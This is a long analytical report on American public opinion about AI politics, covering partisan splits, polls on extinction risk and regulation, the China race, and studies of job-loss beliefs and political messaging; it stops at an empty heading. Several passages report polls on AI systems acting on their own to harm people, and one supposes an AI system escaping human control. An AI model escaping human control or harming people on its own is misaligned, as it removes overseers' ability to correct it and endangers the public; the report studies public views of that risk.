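Saunders claims only that AI divides political elites, such as the donors and advisers within each party. In his account, most voters care more about issues such as inflation, immigration and health care. He expects voters to take up the dispute slowly, and not simply by copying their leaders. Political scientists have long disagreed about how the parties came to divide on race after 1964. In one account, leaders took new positions and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that, as the parties' positions became clearer, many voters moved to the party that already matched their views. If voters respond to AI in the same way, some will switch parties over it rather than adopt their party's position.

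The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, doubts that AI creates a new division. He thinks that only committed, college-educated Democrats care strongly about AI, because it threatens the value of their degrees, and that most Republicans don't care much either way. He sees these Democrats' hostility to AI as an addition to their existing causes, which include opposition to Trump. He predicts that the audience at the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks in favour of AI. Kling's argument resembles Kahan's, since both expect social identity to shape political opinion.

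In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders largely accepted this criticism for voters and admitted that his headline oversold the argument. He still holds that AI divides elites in a new way, because it puts some labour Democrats and populist Republicans on the same side. He also points out a problem for Kling's explanation. Older Democrats are the most hostile to AI, while younger ones, whose degrees may be more exposed, are slightly more favourable. A survey could test the explanation by comparing Democrats of the same age with and without degrees.

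Saunders thinks AI could divide voters more widely if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI, or if a revolt against data centres spreads. If either happens and voters still do not divide over AI within an election cycle or two, he would conclude that he was wrong and that the dispute was only a quarrel among donors.

Later evidence suggests voters were dividing sooner than either writer expected, though mainly along party lines. The wide party gap in the September 2026 polls fits Kling's view that hostility is strongest among Democrats. But just over half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast, so concern extends beyond college-educated Democrats.

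Democratic leaders don't seem to have driven the change alone. Winsor (2026) reported in September, in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, that strategists wanted the party to take up public anger at technology companies but its leaders were reluctant. But Sanders and other critics were speaking out, so Democratic voters were still hearing warnings from politicians they trusted.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests that more than a small group cares about AI. But people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and some voters may have been thinking about a data centre near their home rather than AI itself.

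## Loss of control: a shared fear and a divided response

Politicians disagree about AI even within their own parties, but fairly similar majorities of voters in both parties think advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Questions about survival are usually the closest that polls come to asking about misalignment, but those who answer yes include people who expect terrorists or a hostile government to cause the harm.

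### How far voters agree on the danger

In April 2025, political scientists at UMass Amherst asked a nationally representative sample how AI would affect the economy and society. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 56% of respondents thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

By September 2026 the parties had moved apart on AI companies and the speed of development, but they still had similar views on whether AI threatened human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll of just over 2,000 adults that month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about 70% of people who voted for the Democrat, Kamala Harris,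 in the 2024 presidential election saw at least a moderate chance of this, as did 60% of Trump voters. Among all adults, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, with equal shares among Harris and Trump voters. The 63% may or may not include this group. Politico published the results two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, so many respondents may have answered before hearing it.

Gaps of 7 and 10 points are not much larger than the margin of error for a party gap, which was about 6 points in AP-NORC's poll. They are also much smaller than the 24-point gap YouGov found in the same month on whether AI's risks were very serious. These results fit the theory of worldviews, which predicts little division over a danger that nobody in particular has caused. They support it only weakly, though, because the pollsters recorded party or past vote, not worldview.

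Two other September polls found similar levels of worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which comes closer to misalignment, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

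### Rules that both parties accept

People also agree on many of the proposed remedies. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

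Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation, though they had expected the parties to divide over it as they do over regulating business in general. Party had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for traits such as race, age, income and ideology. Their conclusion that the parties are "of one mind" is too strong. The unadjusted gap was 12 points, and adjusting for ideology removes much of the political difference between the parties, because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans.

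A later survey found a smaller partisan gap on regulation, even though the parties had switched positions on whether to trust AI. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Fox News found in May 2026 that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public over promoting innovation.

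The parties differ more over whether to temporarily stop building powerful AI. The table's last two rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters, groups that don't exactly match Democrats and Republicans.

| Source | Position | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | +12 |
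| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% | +5 |
| Landymore, September 2026 | Pause development | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Landymore, September 2026 | Keep building powerful AI for its benefits | 28% | 40% | −12 |

Part of the 14-point gap in support for a pause arises because more Harris voters than Trump voters see a danger. Suppose that only people who see at least a moderate danger want a pause. Then 83% of worried Harris voters want one (58 out of 70 in every 100 Harris voters), compared with 73% of worried Trump voters (44 out of 60). If worried Trump voters favoured a pause as often as worried Harris voters do, about 50% of all Trump voters would want one, rather than 44%. Fear would then account for 8 points of the gap, and what worried people want done would account for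 the other 6. Sampling error makes this division rough, but it suggests that the two camps respond to the danger somewhat less differently than the headline figures imply.

### When caution could mean falling behind China

Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead over China. Several pollsters have asked voters to weigh keeping that lead against safety.

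*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. About eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans and conservatives were more willing than others to favor rapid progress, but majorities of every group chose caution.

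The polling firm Change Research stated the trade-off more explicitly in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them, although support was higher among Democrats and independents. A year earlier, majorities in every party had told the firm they supported stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

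Politico's respondents were less willing to risk losing the lead. Goddard reports that they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the danger, and that Trump voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Support for caution therefore seems to shrink as the possible loss becomes clearer. A "careful approach" sounds sensible and need not involve any sacrifice, stricter rules might mean losing the lead, and the prospect of slowing down makes that loss easy to imagine. This comparison is only suggestive because three different pollsters asked the questions months apart.

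America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that two-thirds of Americans preferred policies that limited rapid AI development, including 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. The prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI reduced support for restrictions, but even then only a minority favored rapid development.

Most voters in Change Research's 2025 survey supported keeping the lead in AI and slowing China's progress, but voters don't treat this as the most important goal. In the AP-NORC poll, both parties strongly supported keeping AI under human control. Of the goals Ortutay and Sanders mention from that poll, competing with China ranked lowest, with slightly under half of adults calling it extremely or very important. Labow also found that competition with other countries was one of the goals that divided the parties most.

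### Aversion, ranking or cue?

Solution aversion would make people who dislike a slowdown doubt the danger it is meant to reduce. Trump voters were less willing than Harris voters to pause AI development, but 60% of them saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, and they were as likely as Harris voters to be almost certain of it. Only 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, so at least 16% saw the danger and did not choose one. Aversion could still explain some of the 10-point gap in fear, and the poll doesn't rule it out among Trump voters who saw little danger.

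Republicans also show little of the general dislike of AI regulation that solution aversion requires. In a July 2026 survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2026), 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce regulations, almost the same as the 80% of all respondents. Solution aversion would predict that Republicans would object most to such an agency.

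The advocacy group Demand Progress provides a more direct comparison in *National AI Toplines* (2025), because it asked the same 2,257 likely voters about regulating business and regulating AI. When asked what worried them more about government regulation of business, 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans chose one answer. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer, which, judging from other polls, was that the government would do too little. Many Republicans therefore seem to make an exception for AI, though they may still dislike a pause, which is more drastic than an agency or a safety standard.

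A second possibility is that people in both camps fear AI but sincerely rank the two dangers differently. Suppose two people both think a race between the United States and China carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that a slowdown by both countries would reduce it to 5%. They also think that an American slowdown alone would not reduce the risk and would give China the lead, an outcome they consider 5% as bad as extinction. Slowing down alone would then do as much harm as adding 5 percentage points of extinction risk, the same amount a joint slowdown would remove.

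Both should therefore favour an American slowdown only if they think China is more likely than not to join in. If the first person puts that chance at 70%, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If the second puts it at 30%, slowing down has an expected loss of 2 points. Although they have the same fear of AI and the same dislike of losing to China, they want opposite policies because they disagree about how China would behave.

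But public beliefs about China don't obviously explain the split. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was ahead in AI, while 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought the United States was. If Republicans wanted to race because they feared a Chinese lead, one might expect more of them to think China was already ahead. However, people who think the United States is ahead might also want to race, to protect its lead. About a third of each party was not sure who was ahead, so many answers about the race probably rest on little knowledge.

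That uncertainty leaves room for cues from political elites to shape opinion. The argument about China comes largely from Trump and his allies, and Trump voters are the most receptive to it. The older survey by America's New Majority Project found almost no party gap over limiting rapid development, which suggests that Republicans were not always more in favor of moving fast. These cues also seem to affect trust in regulators. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, but Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident that it could.

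Yet the cue has not persuaded most Republicans to put speed first. Their support for strict regulation in the Rutgers survey is especially hard to explain by the cue, since their confidence in AI had risen by 11 points in under two years. Perhaps followers copy a leader's attitude to an industry more readily than they give up their preference for safety rules. They may also have heard conflicting cues. Landymore notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

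Solution aversion fits these polls worst. The polls fit better if Trump voters sincerely rank falling behind China as the greater danger, or if they are following Trump's cue. Both could be true, since a president who keeps talking about China may persuade his followers to fear falling behind. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly varying who makes the argument about China and whether China would also slow down under an agreement that inspectors could check. If Trump voters sincerely fear falling behind, a joint slowdown should win many of them over, whoever proposes it. If they are following a cue, Trump's name should matter more than China's participation. The researchers could also describe each plan and then ask how likely disaster is. Lower estimates after the American-only plan than after the joint one would be evidence of solution aversion.

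### What a high percentage can hide

Pollsters set very different thresholds for worry. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might tell Quinnipiac that they are "somewhat concerned" and tell Politico that the danger is a real possibility, but deny that extinction is likely. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The difference between 27% and 73% doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind over the summer.

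The wording of a question can also make one answer easier. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, then gave weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Some 63% said yes. It would be hard to say no, because even a small possibility justifies a yes and the examples are vivid. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), by contrast, first described AI's uses in fields such as medicine and banking, its potential to create life-saving drugs, and forecasts that it would add several trillion dollars to the world economy, so respondents who expressed worry after reading this had at least considered what might be lost through caution.

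Agreement with a survey statement also reveals little when people can agree with every statement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, while 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. The two shares add up to 125.3%, so at least 25.3% of people agreed with both statements. These beliefs are compatible, but publishing only the first result would make the public look more hostile than it is.

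Quinnipiac's poll shows how much the question format matters. After 73% had expressed concern about human survival, the pollsters asked whether people worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity or about humans using AI to do so. Autonomous agents were chosen by 33%, and human misuse by 52%. Misuse can include crime, war and oppression, so that answer may attract people with quite different fears. Someone very worried about both dangers could also narrowly prefer one answer. The 33% therefore can't be read as the share who fear misalignment, or the 73% as the share who think it the greatest danger of AI.

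Support for stopping AI also falls when polls add a middle option. Landymore reports that 48% of Politico's respondents wanted an outright pause. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Some people who choose a pause when the main alternative is to carry on would probably choose a slowdown if offered one.

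The format also affects how large a lead the Democrats appear to have on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, where 39% said that neither party would do a good job, the Democrats led the Republicans by only 2 points. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 29% the Republicans. Only 13% said there was no difference, an answer they had to volunteer. The Democrats may be ahead among people willing to choose, but many of those people may have little faith in the party they chose.

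### Being worried without putting AI first

People can sincerely fear a danger and still care more about something else when they vote. In the poll Jain describes, 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, while a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

Voters who expected human extinction seem to have been only slightly more likely, if at all, to call AI a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without listing AI, so about 2% thought extinction likely and also listed AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% of voters who listed AI make up about 5% of the remaining 73%. These estimates are imprecise because the survey figures are rounded.

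The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", but there are other explanations. Some may expect the danger to come decades from now, or doubt that either party can prevent it. Others may have answered the question about extinction without having thought about it before, and would not act on their answer. A voter struggling to pay rent can also reasonably put the cost of living first. The poll does not distinguish between these groups, though they would probably react differently to a candidate who promised to control AI.

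Quinnipiac found that 71% of voters would prefer a candidate who supported stricter AI guardrails. The question assumes the candidates are otherwise equal, but real candidates also differ in party and in their positions on abortion, taxes and immigration. A Republican who wants AI guardrails may still never vote for a Democrat who promises them. NBC's November exit poll has a related weakness, because it did not require voters to rank AI against other issues.

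Demand for action can also depend on how a pollster defines caution. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 or over to want careful AI development. But in the Fox News poll of May 2026, 69% of voters under 30 called regulating AI urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 or over. Young people may want companies to go slowly without thinking the government urgently needs to make them.

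Jain argues that priorities can change quickly once people experience harm. He compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison is limited because it was obvious who was responsible for the Court's decision, and the decision affected people's lives at once. Both might also be true if an AI system escaped human control, but might not be true of a near miss that only specialists understood.

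## Job loss: who expects it and what they want done

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Americans and Canadians feared AI taking their jobs more than anything else it might do, including its military use. The political scientist Beatrice Magistro and her co-authors reported this survey finding in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Coming AI Backlash*. They also asked who gains and who loses when a company adopts AI, and what governments should do about it. Respondents disagreed on both questions, and in the United States Trump voters tended to be more pessimistic.

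### Four theories of who wins and who loses

In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) analysed the YouGov survey of 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and learned about a company that used this kind of AI. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the quality and price of its products, and demand for them. They also answered four questions about whether AI would improve the workers' skills or replace them, and how it would affect wages, employment and inequality within an occupation.

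Most people thought the company would profit. On average they expected better products but not lower prices, and few expected wages or hiring to rise.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, the method that Rafe and colleagues used on the Pew data, to find common combinations of answers. The method assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden types, and each type has its own probability of giving each answer. A computer finds the type sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type.

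Suppose there are only two types of people, pessimists and optimists, in equal numbers. Among pessimists, 80% say AI will replace workers, 70% expect worse products and 20% expect better ones. Among optimists, the figures are 30%, 10% and 70%. Someone who predicts both replacement and worse products is a pessimist with probability (0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 95%. Someone who predicts replacement but better products is a pessimist with probability (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7), or about 43%. Because the second person could easily be either type, assigning everyone to their most likely type would blur the differences between types. Borwein and colleagues corrected for this when they compared the types' votes and policy preferences.

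Researchers choose the number of types themselves. Borwein and colleagues chose four, because adding more improved the fit only a little.

| Type | Share | What they expect from AI | More common among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, and products get worse and dearer | Women, middle-aged, white and rural people; Canadians |
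| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers' skills, product quality and profits improve, though prices rise and hiring falls | Men, younger people, graduates, Black and urban people |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Older women; people with little education or income |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little changes | No very distinctive group |

These types reflect different ideas about how AI affects the economy, whereas Rafe and colleagues' types mostly reflected different amounts of worry. Even Complementers tend to expect less hiring. They differ from Substituters mainly in thinking that AI will help the workers who remain and improve what customers buy.

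In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020. In Canada, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to trade unions, and less likely to have voted Liberal. The Substituters' belief is therefore hard to attribute to a single worldview, since it was associated with right-wing voting in one country and left-wing voting in the other. Borwein and colleagues point out that Complementers favoured the party of educated city dwellers in both countries.

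These votes took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so views about ChatGPT cannot have caused them. More likely, people's politics influenced how they saw AI, or their education and where they lived influenced both.

### Delaying job losses or adapting to them

Borwein and colleagues asked respondents to choose up to three of ten policies. Four would help people adapt to a changed job market: retraining, investment in education, more social spending and a basic income. The other six were meant to prevent or delay job losses by regulating AI, taxing automation, subsidising companies to protect jobs, restricting trade, or reducing high-skilled or low-skilled immigration.

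Regulation and retraining were the most popular choices overall. But Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose regulating or taxing AI and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining, but also trade restrictions.

People could choose at most three policies, so their choices show their priorities but not what they opposed. A Substituter who chose an automation tax, AI regulation and lower immigration may also have liked the idea of retraining.

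The same survey included a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario to see which affect people's judgement. Magistro and her co-authors wrote 81 scenarios in which a company adopted AI or moved work abroad, with different effects on jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science. Each respondent judged four scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring.

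In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues report that people responded at least as strongly to changes in prices as to changes in jobs. That comparison depends on the size of the changes the researchers chose, and halving a price is a large change. People also preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats. Because the scenarios varied jobs and prices for both AI and offshoring, this preference suggests that people care about the cause of job losses as well as the number. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), Magistro and her colleagues add that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it eliminated jobs, while Republicans became more sceptical when it threatened employment.

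Respondents also rated possible remedies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), so they did not have to choose between policies. Retraining averaged about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Restrictions on immigration averaged 3.4 and restrictions on trade 3.2.

Magistro and her co-authors write that people in every party ranked retraining first, and Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* repeats this. But the team's own figures contradict the claim for Republicans, who still leaned towards supporting retraining but gave it only about 3.5, compared with 3.5 for trade restrictions and 4.0 for immigration restrictions.

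Limiting immigration would not stop a company from replacing its staff with software, and Magistro and her co-authors argue that it could speed up automation by making labour more expensive. But it does give people someone to blame. Magistro's team cites a study by the political scientist Nicole Wu in which telling Americans that robots threatened jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and turned Democrats against trade. Joe Allen appealed to a similar association between automation and immigration when he spoke of "algorithmic immigrants" in Dallas.

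Politicians can also use the link between immigration and automation to promote AI. In Quebec, the Parti Québécois proposed replacing immigrant workers with automation and robots. A Republican who wants less immigration could therefore support AI as a substitute for foreign workers or oppose it as another threat to American jobs.

This flexibility matters for solution aversion. If Republicans dislike social spending but favour immigration limits, they might admit the threat to jobs more readily when a warning proposes those limits. The survey could not test this, because it did not randomly pair warnings with remedies. It also did not cover more radical ideas, such as public ownership of AI companies.

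Politicians may not share the public's view of the problem. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speakers mostly wanted to support AI adoption and rarely proposed compensation. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

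### Using AI and fearing for one's job

Democrats and Republicans may differ over job loss simply because they do different work, and AI can do more of some jobs than others. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) examined this possibility using 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers in the Gallup Workforce Panel in 2024 and 2025. They assigned independents to the party each had most recently named and left out people who had never named one.

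In spring 2024, 13.2% of Democrats used AI at work at least a few times a week, compared with 9.6% of Republicans. By early 2026, the figures were 30.1% and 25%.

Education explains most of this difference. Across the 2024 and 2025 surveys, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Some 57% of them had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, while 23% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had some college education but no degree. Bloom and Makridis estimate that a degree raised the chance of frequent use by 16.2 points, and some college by 5.3 points, compared with no college. The expected gap from education alone is therefore

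0.27 × 16.2 − 0.07 × 5.3 ≈ 4.0 points.

The remaining 0.8 points are not statistically significant. After Bloom and Makridis also accounted for demographics, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently.

Brookings also combined estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI with local employment figures. It found the highest exposure in urban areas, where more people work in offices or with information, but cautions against treating this pattern as evidence of what people there believe.

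Gallup asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to technology or AI within five years. In the 2025 data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said this was somewhat or very likely, which was not a statistically significant difference. By the first quarter of 2026, Bloom and Makridis found a party gap of 4.2 points. Differences in education and jobs did not explain this gap as they had explained the gap in AI use. Democrats were probably more worried. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans in the Axios Harris poll published in May expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

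Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about job loss seem to have moved apart without a matching change in their experience of AI at work. If fear simply followed exposure, the gap in exposure should have grown too, but the gap in frequent use of AI was 5.3 points at the end of 2025 and 5.1 points in early 2026. Democrats' occupations were slightly more exposed to AI than Republicans', but that difference also barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

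The evidence for this is still thin. The 1-point gap in 2025 had a p-value of 0.359, which implies a margin of error of about 2.1 points. If the 2026 estimate is equally precise, the 3.2-point increase has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it barely exceeds what chance might produce. The exposure measure also covers only what AI could do in an occupation. If mostly Democratic workplaces had begun to freeze hiring, their staff could have good reason to worry even though their tasks had not changed.

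Elite cues or distrust of the new administration could also explain the timing, as well as the wider party gap over AI. The link between job pessimism and party seems to have reversed since 2023, when Substituters leaned towards Trump. But the 2023 survey asked about workers in general, while Gallup asked people about their own jobs.

Expectations also differ by class, across party lines. Semafor reports that in a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. Black workers were more likely than white workers to expect AI to replace them, although Black respondents had been more likely to be Complementers in the 2023 survey. A voter can think that AI helps workers in general and still expect to lose out personally.

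### Three political statements about AI and work

Politicians might be able to turn these fears into political action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). The fieldwork ended on 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election.

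Most respondents (66%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though only 24% correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by predicting patterns. In the Gallup data, by contrast, about 12% of American workers thought they would probably lose their own job to technology.

The researchers then showed most participants a short statement by a fictitious politician with no stated party. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. A comparison group read no statement.

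Participants said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each with a message similar to one of the statements. In the comparison group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want intervention | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
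|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar across countries, but the difference between Italy and Germany is 8.1 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The German effect alone was not statistically significant.

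Fear of job losses can raise support both for delaying AI and for adapting to it. Participants could support as many of nine policies as they liked. Among Americans, the pessimistic statement raised support for taxing robots by 3.4 points and support for education and training by 5.3. Borwein and colleagues let participants choose only up to three policies, which made this pattern harder to see.

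### Movement against prior beliefs

Before showing people the statements, Battiston and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. An AI model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. Most of the rest said they did not know.

The statements mainly influenced people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. The balanced and pessimistic statements increased concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

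Identity protection would predict the reverse, with people resisting an unwelcome message and accepting a welcome one. The result suggests that views on AI and jobs had not yet become a sign of group membership in late 2024. It may also have occurred because people who already feared job losses and wanted intervention could hardly become more concerned on these questions, while optimists could.

The survey also included both of Kahan's worldview scales. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by worldview or political ideology in how people reacted to the statements. The result might have been different if the statements had come from a named Democrat or Republican, because participants would then have known which side was speaking.

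Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarization. Their index multiplies the share of optimists by the share of pessimists, then by four, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when people split evenly between the two. It started at 0.331 for beliefs about jobs and was about half that among people who signed a petition. But the index also falls when one side becomes dominant. A public made up entirely of pessimists would score zero, so a low score does not mean people hold moderate views.

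### Did the statements reduce mobilization?

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one. After reading the pessimistic statement, people were 0.8 points more willing to sign a petition, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The true effect could be a small rise or fall, but a fall as large as those after the other two statements is unlikely.

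The pessimistic statement increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training, a group that probably overlaps with the first. Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI became more likely to choose the pessimistic petition, but not more likely to sign a petition overall. Battiston and colleagues examined a dozen groups, so one or two apparent effects could arise by chance, though the shift towards the pessimistic petition among older people is too strong to dismiss easily.

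Even the drops in willingness to sign after the other statements may not be real. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, and some gave up. The comparison group, which had nothing to read, ended with 3,304 people, while the other groups had between 2,650 and 2,773. If careless participants tend to click on a petition without meaning it, the questions would have removed some of them, but only from the groups that read a statement. Willingness to sign would then look lower in those groups even if the statements had persuaded nobody.

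Battiston and colleagues' results held after they adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, but they did not adjust for carelessness. The falls also roughly doubled when they excluded people who had made several mistakes on the questions. They take this as a sign that the statements affected attentive readers more, but removing careless people from only some of the groups would have a similar effect.

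Comparing the statements with each other avoids most of this problem, because everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it. People were 3.8 points more willing to sign after reading the pessimistic statement than after reading the optimistic one, which is more than the margin of error of about 2.7 points. A politician who talks about AI therefore seems to mobilise people better with a warning than with reassurance.

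All these figures measure stated intentions. Across the whole sample, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 signatures appeared on Change.org, equal to about 3% of the sample. The link came at the end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment cannot show whether any statement changed how many people actually signed. They calculate that the same signing rate would produce 6.8 million signatures across the United States, but this assumes that everyone would spend fifteen minutes thinking about the subject and then receive a direct link.

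### Does a result from 2024 still apply?

Battiston and colleagues argued that parties were neglecting AI because politicians had little to gain from an issue on which the public was uncertain and messages pulled people towards the middle. In the United States, politicians no longer neglect the issue. Sanders and Hawley have made the threat to workers a theme, and AI companies have spent heavily on elections.

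The finding that people moved against their prior beliefs is the least likely to still hold, because the people studied knew little about AI and heard from a politician with no party. Americans have since heard much more about AI from politicians they recognise, and the parties now disagree about how worrying it is. A message from a known opponent might now strengthen people's existing views instead of weakening them.

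The effects had also disappeared about two months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between people who had read different statements. The effect of a single speech about AI probably still fades as quickly. Effects may last longer when campaigns repeat their messages or when people have lost work to AI themselves.

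The 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians may be out of date for the same reasons. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a project to track how these beliefs change. The plan is to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The results should show whether Substituters still lean Republican, and whether people who come to expect job losses also come to prefer delaying them.

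## Concentration of power: one worry with different culprits

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both warn that AI will destroy jobs and object to the power it gives a few technology companies. Others also fear concentrated power, but expect officials, a foreign government or a regulator to hold it. The theory of worldviews predicts this disagreement, since egalitarians should be quickest to suspect companies and individualists quickest to suspect officials.

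### Who would hold the power

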